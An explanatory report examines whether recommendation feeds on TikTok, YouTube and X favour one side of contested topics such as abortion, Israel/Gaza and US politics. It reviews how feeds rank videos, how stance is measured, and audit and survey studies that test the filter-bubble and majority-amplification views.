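# Do recommendation algorithms favour one stance on contested topics, and is it the majority's?

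## How a feed chooses videos and how its stance is measured

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items a user sees by predicting what that user will watch or react to. The resulting stream of items is called a feed. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example, and Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X have similar feeds. These feeds draw heavily on accounts the user has never followed, so a video about abortion or vaccines often appears because the software ranked it highly, not because the user looked for it.

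Researchers have asked whether feeds promote one stance on contested questions, and if so which. A stance is the side that an item or a person takes on a two-sided question. Some researchers think that feeds mostly show users the stance they already hold. Others think that feeds amplify whichever stance is already dominant, or that they favour one political side whatever their users believe. Sceptics suspect that much of the apparent tilt comes from what creators upload, who is watching and faulty statistics. Much of this disagreement is about measurement, and it is hard to follow without knowing how a feed works and what researchers compare it with.

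### From upload to feed

The platforms publish short descriptions of their systems, which give the same main steps. The most recent one for short videos is Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026. The system first gathers candidates: reels from accounts the user follows, reels similar to those the user recently interacted with, and reels from similar accounts. A lightweight model cuts these to between 10 and 100. Further models predict how the user will respond to each remaining reel, and the system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the reels by it. The cut-offs vary by product. In Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, about 100 reels reach the final ranking. On Facebook's Video tab, the first cut leaves about 1,000 videos and the top 200 get a score, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*.

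TikTok describes the same core process with some additions. Only videos that have passed moderation enter the pool. After ranking, a similarity check replaces videos that are too much like their neighbours (because they use the same sound, for instance), and separate rules make sure the feed includes creators from the user's region.

The models predict behaviour. For Reels, Meta lists predictions of how long the user will watch and whether they will finish the reel, like it, skip it, hide it or ask to see less like it. Instagram's models also predict whether someone will watch more of a reel than 95% of the people who watched reels of that length. TikTok's list includes comments, shares, follows and taps on the soundtrack. These lists are partial, but none includes a prediction of whether the user agrees with the video.

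X, whose feed mixes text posts with video, has published code for its For You feed along with the formula that combines the predictions:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the predicted probability that the user will do a particular thing with the post. X names fifteen such actions. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has weight 1, a share 2 and a report −20. Post A has predicted probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001, and scores 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. Post B has 0.08, 0.05 and 0.004, and scores 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.10, so A goes first. If the company raises the weight of a share to 3, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.15, so B goes first, though no user has changed. X's description gives the form of the sum but not the weights, and platforms change their weights often, as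 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out when discussing Twitter's earlier published formula.

In the last step, the system adds whatever the user does with a video to the history it uses to make its next predictions about that user. These responses also affect other people's feeds. Meta predicts watch time partly from how many others have viewed a reel and how many finished it. YouTube divides its signals into personalisation and "content performance", meaning how well a video does when the system offers it to viewers. The systems also compare users. In TikTok's example, if you and another user engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will like a third video from that user's history.

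Stance can affect what a feed shows even when no video is labelled by stance. If people finish the same anti-vaccine videos, the system will treat them as similar and can show each of them more of what the others finished. If a stance's videos hold attention unusually well, the system may also show them to people who never showed an interest in that stance, and their popularity may then lead it to recommend them more. TikTok includes "content neutrality" among its aims, meaning impartiality about the content it recommends. That aim concerns the system's design, and a system designed this way can still recommend one stance much more than another.

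In January 2026 a new, majority American-owned company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took charge of TikTok's US app and announced that it would retrain the recommender system on US user data. In May the Office of Senator Markey complained in a letter that the company had released little further information about this. In July the Department of Justice (2026) wrote in a legal opinion that the venture "has revised" the system. Audits of American TikTok from before these changes measured an earlier version, and nobody outside the company can say how much of what they found still applies.

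### Favouring, compared with what?

A feed favours a stance if it shows that stance more than we would expect from some baseline. People often claim this without stating the baseline, which leaves the claim without a definite meaning.

Suppose a platform's users disagree about whether cities should close their centres to cars, and 60% of them support closure, according to surveys. Of the uploaded videos on the subject, 80% support closure. Researchers record every user's feed and find that closure is supported by 90% of the videos on the subject in supporters' feeds and 50% of those in opponents' feeds. If everyone sees the same number of these videos, the average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. In the feed of a new account that shows no interest in anything, 74% of the videos on the subject also support closure.

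| Baseline | What it gives | Reading of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| User opinion | 60% support | Favours support by 14 points |
| Supply | 80% support | Favours opposition by 6 points |
| Unpersonalised feed | 74% support | Favours neither |
| The opposite side's feeds | Supporters see 90% agreement, opponents 50% | Supporters meet more agreement, by 40 points |

All four readings are correct, and they answer different questions.

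User opinion is the baseline for judging whether a feed represents its users. The user majority is the stance that most users hold. It may differ from the content majority, the stance that most available videos take, because the people who make videos about a subject may be an unusual group. People may also hold an opinion without wanting to watch videos about it.

Supply means the items that creators upload, before any ranking. Using it as a baseline separates the recommender system's effect on the feed from the creators' effect, which matters if one side makes more videos. Counting uploads is an awkward way to measure supply because it gives a spam account with a thousand clips a thousand times the weight of a broadcaster with one.

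An unpersonalised feed is supposed to show what the system does before it knows anything about the user, but no feed is completely blank, because region, language and general popularity still shape it. A chronological feed, such as Instagram's newest-first option, removes the ranking but still depends on whom the user follows. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used TikTok accounts that skipped every video to approximate an unpersonalised feed. Skipping is itself a signal, so the later phases of the study ran two such accounts side by side, one that started with 200 skipped videos in its history and one that started with none.

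Whether the system appears to treat the two sides alike also depends on whether we compare their final feeds or how much each feed has changed from a new account's. In the invented case, opponents see far fewer videos they agree with than supporters do. But compared with a new account's feed, personalisation has raised the share of such videos more for opponents (by 24 points, from 26% to 50%) than for supporters (by 16 points, from 74% to 90%).

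### The stance balance

Studies often compress all this into one number. If S is the number of supporting items in a feed and O the number of opposing ones,

stance balance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The result runs from +1, when every item supports, to −1, when every item opposes. The supporting share is (1 + balance) / 2. A balance of +0.48 means 74% support and 26% opposition, as in the example above, and a balance of −0.5 means 25% support and 75% opposition. A difference of 0.1 in balance is a difference of only 5 percentage points in the supporting share.

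The balance does not measure how much of the feed is about the subject. Nine supporting videos and one opposing video give +0.8 whether the user saw them among ten videos or among a thousand. The balance also excludes neutral items.

The measured stance also depends on the videos' labels, which now usually come from a language model. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes how a Slovak research institute used one in an audit of TikTok. GPT-4.1 assigned each video a topic and a stance based on its description, author and speech transcript. On 50 hand-labelled videos per topic, it got the stance right for 100% of the flat-earth videos, 98% of those on climate change, 94% on US politics and 90% on vaccines. The mistakes were on videos of mixed stance, where human labellers also agreed less. This accuracy is good, but the errors can still distort the measurement.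 If a tenth of supporting videos were labelled as opposing and a tenth of opposing videos as supporting, a feed of only supporting videos would score +0.8 instead of +1, and real differences between feeds would look smaller than they are.

### Filter bubbles

In this report, a filter bubble is a feed in which personalisation leaves a user seeing mostly items that agree with them. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, popularised the term with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about filter bubbles to 2009, when Google began tailoring search results to each user.

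People are in a filter bubble only if software personalises what they see, whereas people in an echo chamber seek out the like-minded themselves. Writers blur the two terms, and Areeb and colleagues note that media scholars tend to say "echo chamber" where researchers in information retrieval say "filter bubble". The definition also excludes feeds that are one-sided for everyone. The supporter in the invented example sees 90% agreement but would have seen 74% on a fresh account, so only 16 points come from personalisation. If every user of a platform saw the same 90%, the supporters among them would not be in a filter bubble.

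### How researchers look inside

Outsiders can't inspect the live system with its current weights, so they study it indirectly.

A sock-puppet account is one that researchers run to imitate a user and record the resulting feed. They first seed the account by having it watch or like chosen items until the system infers an interest and a stance. Kaplan and colleagues had each account search for a topic and watch the first 25 results. Each account then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers also found a way to clone an account's history, so that copies with the same past could then behave differently. Their topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting, which have no stances in the sense used here, but the same method can be applied to contested topics.

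The strength of this method is that researchers fix each account's behaviour, so a difference between two feeds can't be due to users' own tastes. The weakness is that the behaviour is unrealistic. KInIT's accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their assigned topic and stance, and skipped those that took the other side. Real people are less consistent. In a study described by the University of Washington (2024), TikTok users watched only about 55% of videos to the end. Processing delays can also affect the feed. KInIT needed a very fast transcription model, because an account that stays on a 15-second clip for a few seconds while software identifies the topic has already signalled interest. Sock-puppet studies also tend to use few accounts, and treating many videos from one account as independent observations is an error called pseudoreplication.

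Platform data interfaces let approved researchers download information about videos in bulk, including view counts. This makes them the natural source for measuring supply and reach (the number of views an item or stance receives). The data generally don't show who saw a video or why. High reach for one stance could come from the ranking, a larger audience that wanted it, or links shared elsewhere, and researchers can't separate these causes using view totals alone.

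User surveys are the only direct way to find out what users believe, so any claim about what most users believe depends on them. They are much weaker evidence about what feeds show, because people have poor memory of the videos they scrolled past.

Donated data come from real users who share their viewing histories or let researchers record what they see. The data show feeds shaped by months of ordinary use. But donors are volunteers and may not resemble other users. Their histories also mix what the system offered with what they chose, so researchers can't tell from a one-sided history alone whether the recommendations or the user's choices caused the imbalance.

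Randomised experiments can separate them. Researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds, such as a ranked one and a chronological one, and compare what the groups see or come to think. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the feed. But it reflects everything that differs between the two feeds, including any change in topics, authors and time spent, and the result holds only for the platform, period and alternative feed studied. Such studies usually need either the platform's cooperation or software that rearranges the feed in a browser.

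### "Support" and "oppose" are labels

Every method requires someone to decide what counts as support. In KInIT's audit, a video offering proof that the earth is flat supports the flat-earth topic, and a video debunking the idea opposes it. For vaccines, the supporting side is pro-vaccination. A balance of +0.8 therefore means a feed full of mainstream medical opinion on vaccines, but a feed full of fringe belief on flat earth. An average across the two topics would be meaningless, as would a general finding that a platform "favours opposition".

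The labels can also be broad. For climate change, the instructions put both denial of warming and opposition to climate policies under "oppose", so a video by someone who accepts the science but dislikes a particular carbon rule gets the same label as a denier's. The model could only label videos "support" or "oppose", even when they argued both sides. "US politics", another of the audit's topics, isn't a claim, so a figure for opposition to it can't be interpreted without knowing whom or what the videos oppose.

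## The view that feeds return each user's own stance

People who worry about filter bubbles and people who defend the platforms often agree that recommender systems do not inherently favour either side. On this view, a system infers which side each user is on and recommends more content from that side, so any slant in a feed reflects the user's own stance.

TikTok (2023) made this argument when critics pointed out that many more of its videos carried pro-Palestinian hashtags than pro-Israeli ones. It said in November 2023 that its algorithm "doesn't 'take sides'" and bases recommendations on what people have engaged with before. It added that young Americans were less supportive of Israel long before the app existed, citing Gallup polls back to 2010. A 2026 legal note in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, argues similarly that the system predicts preferences from past interactions and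 that no programmer is "disfavoring" any content. A company's defence of itself is weak evidence, but the argument fits the platforms' published lists of what their algorithms predict, which don't include the side a post takes.

A system can learn a stance this way if the two sides make different videos. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On* found almost no TikTok videos with both pro-Israel and pro-Palestine hashtags, and concluded that the two sides are "better thought of as separate topics". If that is right, a system that can tell gamers from cooks can also tell supporters of the two sides apart.

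### What mirror-image feeds would look like

If each feed simply returns its user's stance, the two sides should have mirror-image feeds. Supporters and opponents of a claim would see the same share of videos they agree with, whatever the majority thinks. Call that share a, and let p be the share of users who support the claim. If everyone sees the same number of videos on the subject, the supporting share across all feeds is

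p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

If 60% of users support a position and 80% of the videos in each user's feed match that user's stance, 56% of all recommended videos will support the position (0.48 from supporters' feeds plus 0.08 from opponents'). If every video matched, the share would be 60%. So the platform as a whole should never look more one-sided than its users. If it does, either one side watches more videos on the subject or feeds match one side's stance more often than the other's.

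A weaker claim is that each side sees more of its own stance than the other side does. This could be true even if 90% of the content in one side's feed agreed with that side and only 40% did in the other's. Most of the evidence below supports the weaker claim, but people often cite it as support for the stronger one.

### How fast TikTok learns an interest

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025; journal version February 2026) measured how quickly a feed adapts to its user. Between June and August 2024, the researchers ran 42 sock-puppet accounts through American servers. A third of the accounts were set up to favour gaming, a third food and a third both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's assigned interests. If it did, the account liked it, rewatched it up to three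 times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account scrolled on after playing 5–10% of it. Most accounts ran for about a week, and they watched about 3,000 videos each on average.

The researchers then looked for the point at which matching videos suddenly became more common. On average it came after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Most accounts reached it within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, gaming videos made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food videos made up 52% of the food accounts' feeds. Nearly all of this came from personalisation, since gaming never made up much more than 10% of a food account's feed, and food never reached 4% of a gaming account's.

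The matching videos also had fewer likes than the rest, so personalisation moved these feeds away from what was generally popular. We would expect this if the system selects videos by each user's preferences rather than by overall popularity.

Variety fell as the share of matching videos rose. Baumann and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different hashtags shown to an account by the total number of hashtags. The correlation between this ratio and the share of matching videos was −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, since gaming videos tend to reuse gaming hashtags. On average, a third of the videos shown even to gaming accounts were about something else.

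The authors suggest that gaming may have done better than food because gaming videos hold attention better, are more plentiful or are easier for the system to classify. Two stances could differ in the same ways. If pro-vaccination videos were more plentiful and easier to recognise than anti-vaccination ones, a system with no preferred side would still build a tighter bubble around one group than the other. The audit therefore supports the mechanism behind the filter-bubble view but gives a reason to doubt that it produces equally tight bubbles on both sides.

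Another difficulty comes from the accounts with two interests, which responded to gaming and food in the same way. Of these 14 accounts, 11 got more gaming than food, and some nearly lost one of their interests. One feed was 91% gaming and 2% food; another was 81% food and under 1% gaming. Each like brings more of the same, so a small early difference can grow. Someone undecided about a political question could end up with a one-sided feed in the same way. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, found that accounts seeded with both stances on US politics drifted towards one.

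The averages should be treated with some caution. Gaming accounts started in the first half of June got 53–66% gaming videos, while those started after mid-July got 78–92%, although they all followed the same rules. The study also lacks an unpersonalised comparison, because TikTok removed the accounts that showed no interest in anything. Neither gaming nor food involves opposing stances, and Baumann and colleagues call for the same test on controversial subjects.

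### Whether TikTok learns a political side

Yan and Wu (2026) tested this with American politics in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*. In April 2025 they created 25 accounts, training ten as left-leaning and ten as right-leaning and leaving five untrained. In a pilot, passively watching many partisan election videos had not given the feeds a clear political side, so they had each trained account search for five partisan channels by name and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. Left-leaning accounts searched for channels including Kamala Harris, CNN and MSNBC, and right-leaning accounts for channels including Donald Trump, Fox News and Newsmax. The accounts did not like or follow anything, to avoid affecting real users.

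The left-leaning accounts' feeds were 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, with the rest neutral or not political. The right-leaning accounts' feeds were 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning. The stance balance towards the account's own side was very similar for both groups, at 0.80 for left-leaning accounts and 0.74 for right-leaning ones.

However, these figures cover only the 17 accounts that passed a check. To pass, an account's feed had to be more than 35% political, with more content matching the assigned side than opposing it. Yan and Wu gave failing accounts up to two more days of training and then dropped the three that still failed, one on the left and two on the right. The remaining feeds were therefore certain to lean towards the assigned side, but they could differ in how far they leaned.

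Other audits have also found that partisan accounts mostly get content from their own side. Pecher and colleagues found this for several contested topics on TikTok, and Yan and Wu cite a six-week audit of X that found it for both left- and right-leaning accounts. It is less certain that the effect is equally strong on both sides. In 323 sock-puppet experiments, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*) found more content that agreed with the account's side in Republican accounts' feeds than in Democratic ones.

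Real users' histories fit the filter-bubble view too. Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues (2026), in *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, analysed viewing histories that 624 people donated around Germany's 2025 federal election. About 5% of the videos were political, and most of those matched the user's stated preferences. The researchers saw no clear sign that the system favoured extreme content. But most of the donors had voted for the Greens or the Left, according to the University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025), so a system that showed left-wing videos to everybody would also match most donors' preferences.

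### Whether comments follow the user's side

Yan and Wu trained their accounts mainly to find out whether TikTok also personalises the comments under a video. They picked 65 videos about the 2024 election that came from centrist channels and had many comments from both sides, and recorded the first 50 comments each account saw.

All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but sometimes in a different order. The researchers compared accounts by counting the edits needed to turn one account's list into another's. For most videos, left- and right-leaning accounts differed no more from each other than accounts on the same side did, but for about a quarter, the gap between the two sides was substantial.

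Showing users comments in different orders does not necessarily put the ones they agree with nearer the top. Of the 14 videos with the strongest reordering, only five had enough comments from both sides to check this, and all five came from the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of these, right-leaning accounts were more likely to see right-leaning comments near the top. Left-leaning comments followed no clear pattern. On one video, left-leaning accounts were more likely to find one in fourth place, and on another, right-leaning accounts were.

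Yan and Wu call this part exploratory, with good reason. Two kinds of comment, ten positions and five videos make 100 comparisons. About five of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper describes about seven that passed. TikTok does reorder some comments by political side, but these results are very weak evidence that it puts comments the user agrees with first.

### YouTube in 2023

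Much of the earlier research on filter bubbles concerned YouTube. For *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, which were browser profiles not signed in to Google. Each profile played 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five groups ranging from very left to very right. The researchers classified the videos by whether the people who had shared them on Twitter followed well-known liberals or conservatives. After the training, they recorded each profile's YouTube homepage.

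| Homepage recommendations | Very-left profiles | Very-right profiles |
|---|---|---|
| First video is from the same group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First video is on the same side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First eight videos: same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight videos: opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

Left-wing and right-wing profiles both saw mostly videos that matched their own politics, but the right-wing profiles saw more of them. The gap widened when the profiles followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions. After 20 videos, the share of very-right videos had grown by 37% for very-right profiles, while the share of very-left videos had hardly changed for very-left profiles.

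Results from profiles that favoured neither side help explain this. For profiles trained on centrist videos, the first recommendation was right-leaning or very right 44% of the time and centrist 30% of the time. Profiles trained on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos got heavily right-slanted homepages. YouTube appears to have personalised recommendations in both directions, on top of a rightward lean in what it showed all the profiles. Comparing only the two partisan groups could not separate that lean from the personalisation.

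*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite lean. Even accounts with no viewing history got more left-leaning than right-leaning videos, and accounts entered left-wing bubbles faster than right-wing ones and had more trouble leaving them. Neither this team nor Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube treated left-wing and right-wing accounts symmetrically. Both teams used artificial accounts, however. A 2021 study of real users' browsing by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that recommendations drove people to radical videos.

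More recent work suggests that both audits left out some of the data YouTube has about its users. Google's trackers on news sites can record what somebody reads outside YouTube. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had 100 sock puppets visit news articles and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims in Chrome, which allowed the tracking, but not in Brave, which blocks it. The increase was 0.013 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and the researchers have not yet measured political slant. If the effect extends to politics, though, a real user's recommendations may reflect their stance in ways that an audit based only on watched videos would miss.

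### Users who mostly see what they disagree with

In *Majority Rules*, Matsumoto, Coehlo and colleagues (2026) surveyed American TikTok users, whose behaviour, unlike that of sock puppets, is not scripted by researchers. Among firmly pro-Israel users, 44.1% recalled seeing mostly videos they disagreed with, and 24.9% mostly videos they agreed with. For firmly pro-life users, the figures were 29.9% and 19.9%. They conclude that this appears to rule out a filter bubble for these users.

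Someone who holds the filter-bubble view could answer that memory is unreliable and infuriating videos are easier to remember. They could also say that people watch infuriating videos to the end, so the system recommends more of them. That may well happen, but then the feed is returning videos that hold a user's attention, and these can oppose the user's stance.

Neither selective memory nor angry viewing explains why the two sides differ so much. Both can affect pro-choice users too, but only 0.5% of the firmly pro-choice users said they saw mostly videos they disagreed with. Unless pro-life users are far more prone to one or the other, something besides their own stance is shaping what they see.

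## The view that feeds magnify the stance that already dominates

Pro-life users' TikTok feeds may depend less on their own stance than on which stance dominates the platform. On this view, once one side of a debate dominates, everybody's feed tilts towards it, so people who reject that side mostly see their opponents' content.

Recommender systems can magnify the dominant stance without anyone intending it, because they rank a video partly by how other people responded to it, and those people are rarely divided evenly. In an invented example, 65% of the people who watch videos about abortion are pro-choice and 35% are pro-life, and everyone finishes half of the videos they agree with and 30% of those they disagree with. This audience would finish a pro-choice video 43% of the time (0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 30) and a pro-life video 37% of the time. The difference is only six points, but a system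 that ranked by these averages alone would put every pro-choice video above every pro-life one, even in pro-life users' feeds. Real systems also use each person's own history, which should push pro-life videos back up for pro-life users. People who hold this view think the effect of the averages often outweighs that correction.

The view is about the majority stance in the content, which may not be the majority stance among users. The 65% in the example are people who watch videos on the subject, and among those viewers a small, keen group can easily outnumber a larger, less interested one.

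### Counting videos and views

The main evidence comes from a March 2026 study by Matsumoto and colleagues. It included the survey of TikTok users mentioned earlier, but the larger part was a count of what the platform held and what people watched.

The researchers used TikTok's data interface to download 1.2 million videos posted by American accounts. About 560,000 were about abortion and were posted from April to August 2022, when the Supreme Court's draft decision to overturn Roe v. Wade leaked and the Court issued its final decision. Another 641,000 were about Israel and Hamas and were posted from 30 September 2023 to 31 January 2024. The researchers searched for 74 hashtags on abortion and 117 on Israel/Hamas, including slogans from both sides. They had rejected gun control because opinions on it didn't divide neatly in two, so the results come from two debates with unusually clear sides.

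They then labelled 3,850 of the videos by hand as pro-choice or pro-life (or pro-Palestine or pro-Israel), neutral, unrelated, or no longer viewable. Two people labelled the first 100 videos on each topic separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for abortion and 0.98 for Israel/Hamas. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1.) The researchers also tried three language models from 2024 and 2025, which got 71% to 84% of the labels right and often labelled one-sided videos neutral.

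For each topic, they drew a sample of 500 videos, all with the same chance of selection, to estimate each stance's share of uploads. They drew another 500 with each video's chance of selection proportional to its views, to estimate each stance's share of all views. The remaining 1,850 videos came from smaller weekly samples, also weighted by views.

To estimate what users believed, Matsumoto and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew had asked adults about abortion in June and July 2022 and about Israel and Hamas in February 2024. No survey from either period had asked people both what they thought and whether they used TikTok, so the researchers weighted each age group's answers by its share of TikTok's adult users, 76% of whom are under 50.

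| Stance | Users with a stance | Videos with a stance (95% interval) | Views of those videos (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | 65.5% | 96.5% (94.5–97.9) | 96.3% (93.9–97.7) |
| Pro-Palestine | 46.3% | 88.2% (84.4–91.2) | 80.9% (76.5–85.1) |

Views favoured the pro-choice side by 31 points more than user opinion did, and the pro-Palestine side by 35 points more. The uploads were already at least as lopsided as the views, so these totals alone can't show that the ranking magnified the imbalance. Matsumoto and colleagues make no claim about the cause, which could be creators, viewers, TikTok or all three.

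The user shares are the least reliable figures in the table because the researchers adjusted only for age. If TikTok's users are more left-wing than other Americans of the same age, the true pro-choice and pro-Palestine shares are higher than the table shows. This could shrink the gap on abortion but not close it, since nearly every user would have to be pro-choice for the gap to close. On Israel and Palestine, it could change which side most users support. The researchers acknowledge that the two sides may be within each other's margin of error, so this study does not show that TikTok promoted a minority view.

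The comparison also leaves out the 42% of users who sympathised equally with both peoples or with neither, some of whom presumably posted videos. If someone who sympathised equally with both posted about civilians killed in Gaza, the annotators would label the video pro-Palestine, because their rules counted any expression of sympathy for Palestinians. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing people's overall sympathies with what they expressed in a single video.

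Even so, the figures are hard to explain if feeds simply match each user's stance. If all users saw only videos they agreed with and watched equal numbers of them, pro-choice videos would get 65.5% of the views. To reach 96.3%, the average pro-choice user would have to watch about 14 times as many abortion videos as the average pro-life user. For Israel and Palestine, the average pro-Palestine user would have to watch about five times as many as the average pro-Israel user. If both sides instead watched equal numbers, pro-choice videos must have made up at least 89% of what pro-life users saw, and pro-Palestine videos at least 64% of what pro-Israel users saw. These figures are rough because the view totals include views from people with no stance and from teenagers, whom Pew did not survey, but a 14-to-1 difference in viewing still seems unlikely.

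### Whether missing videos could explain the gap

If the search had missed many pro-life or pro-Israel videos, the imbalance would be partly an illusion. Matsumoto and colleagues checked this by looking for well-known pro-life accounts that news reports had mentioned. Most were already in the data, had posted nothing during the period, or had since gone private or disappeared. One exception was a popular account that had posted 205 videos in the period, of which the data interface returned only one. Its relevant videos had only 4% as many likes as the pro-life videos the search did find. Creators sometimes disguise words to get past moderation ("aborshun", for example), but searching for such spellings found only 772 videos, most of which also had an ordinary hashtag.

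For pro-life videos to reach 34.5% of views, matching pro-life users' share, the search would have to have missed more than 12 pro-life views for every one it found, even if it missed no pro-choice views.

Deleted videos are a harder problem. The researchers collected the abortion videos in January 2024 and the Israel/Hamas videos in June 2025, more than a year after people posted them. Videos that disappeared between collection and labelling accounted for 11.4% of the views in the abortion sample. If all of them had been pro-life, the pro-life share of views would rise from 3.7% to about 16%, still less than half the pro-life share of users. But the researchers could not count videos that disappeared before collection, so they would not know if moderators had removed more videos from one side or if creators on one side had deleted more of their own.

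The Israel/Hamas data have further gaps. The interface returned errors for 12 days in October and November 2023, and the researchers could not recover the videos from those days. They also searched only for American accounts, which excluded the governments involved and every foreign creator, although American users see foreign videos too. One pro-Palestine creator with more than 230,000 followers was missing from the data, probably because the account was based abroad. The study therefore covers only the American part of an international debate, and foreign videos might have made American feeds more or less one-sided.

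### Changes from week to week

The weekly samples show whether the imbalance was there from the start. Each week's total includes all the views ever received by the videos published that week, including neutral ones.

For abortion, the pro-life share peaked at 21.8% two weeks before the leak. Pro-choice videos had more than 80% of the views in most weeks and more than 97% in each of the last six. Since each weekly sample had only 50 videos, "more than 97%" means at most one video in the sample was pro-life or neutral.

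The pattern was different for videos about the war. Among videos from the week of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, pro-Israel ones got 44.7% of the views, pro-Palestine ones 23.4% and neutral ones 31.9%. These shares correspond to about 21, 11 and 15 videos in the sample, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so Matsumoto and colleagues describe the week as fairly even. Among the next week's videos, the pro-Palestine share was 53.7% and the pro-Israel share 9.8%. The pro-Palestine share passed 67% the week after that and stayed above 60% until the end of January, while the pro-Israel share never exceeded 19.5%.

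This reversal fits poorly with the simplest form of the view. If feeds magnified whichever stance was ahead, pro-Israel videos should have benefited from their early lead, but they lost it within a week, as attention moved from the attack to Israel's military response. The lead may have been only sampling noise, and a week may be too short for a lead to build on itself. But a change in what people wanted to post and watch fits the data at least as well. The view fits the following months better, because the dominant stance stayed dominant, though that would also happen if creators kept uploading the same mix.

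### What each side remembered seeing

In December 2024, Matsumoto and colleagues surveyed 450 American TikTok users, asking whether they had seen a lot of content about each topic and, if so, whether most of it agreed with them. They counted people as "firm" if they chose the most extreme answer, such as wanting abortion to be illegal in all cases.

| Respondents | Mostly agreed | Mostly disagreed | Mostly neither | Saw little or none |
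|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly pro-choice | 55.7% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 34.2% |
| Leaning pro-choice | 31.2% | 5.7% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| Leaning pro-life | 10.1% | 21.6% | 17.2% | 51.1% |
| Firmly pro-life | 19.9% | 29.9% | 10.8% | 39.5% |
| Firmly pro-Palestine | 58.0% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Leaning pro-Palestine | 39.0% | 16.1% | 32.6% | 12.3% |
| Leaning pro-Israel | 18.8% | 23.3% | 28.1% | 29.9% |
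| Firmly pro-Israel | 24.9% | 44.1% | 12.5% | 18.5% |

On both topics, users on the side that dominated the platform mostly remembered seeing content that agreed with their views. Users on the other side, whether they held their view firmly or only leaned towards it, were more likely to remember content that disagreed with them. The two sides' answers differed far more than chance would explain. There is also no sign in the table that pro-choice users watch many times more abortion content than pro-life users, since similar shares of firm respondents on each side had seen little or none.

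Matsumoto and colleagues conclude that TikTok is neither neutral nor a perfect filter bubble. They think users' answers appear to rule out a filter bubble for pro-life and pro-Israel users. They are more cautious about users on the dominant side, because they asked only which stance was most common in a person's feed and so can't tell whether pro-choice users saw some pro-life videos or none. Personalisation may also do little to explain why pro-choice users' feeds matched their views, since nearly all the abortion videos people watch are pro-choice.

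Personalisation still seems to have had some effect. If TikTok had shown everybody the same mix, in which about 4% of views went to pro-life videos, hardly any pro-life users would have seen mostly videos they agreed with. Yet a fifth of the firmly pro-life respondents said they had. Most likely, feeds adapt to each user but draw on a very uneven pool of videos, so the same adaptation gives the two sides quite different amounts of agreement.

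The paper overstates its result in one place, where it says that most users on the opposing side recalled mostly disagreeing content. The table shows no such majority in either firm group. Excluding respondents who saw little on the topic raises the figures to roughly half, at about 54% for firmly pro-Israel respondents and 49% for firmly pro-life ones.

The groups were probably small, too. The published tables omit their sizes, but in the Pew estimate only 8.2% of TikTok users wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases. If the respondents were similar, about 37 of the 450 were firmly pro-life, and a figure of 30% for a group that small would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The pattern across all the groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

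The survey also took place more than two years after the last of the abortion videos and almost a year after the last of the war videos. A later count found pro-Palestine videos still dominant in September 2025, but there is no similar check for abortion. Respondents answered from memory, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to see videos on these topics.

### Whether users mistake the feed for their peers

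Matsumoto and colleagues worry that such feeds give people a false idea of what other users think. A pro-life user who treated the feed as an opinion poll would conclude that almost nobody on TikTok agreed with them, when about a third of users did. But the survey had no question about what respondents thought other users believed, so we have to look at other studies to find out whether people draw this conclusion.

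The closest studies test whether a feed changes people's ideas of what others normally post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a preprint, describes four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Ranking posts by engagement filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and in line with the reader's own group. Participants then overestimated how often people post such things, and this was linked to a stronger intention to do so themselves. A different ranking method reduced the number of these posts but made participants underestimate how common some of them were. Participants seem to have used the feed as a sample of what others do, without correcting for how the software had selected it.

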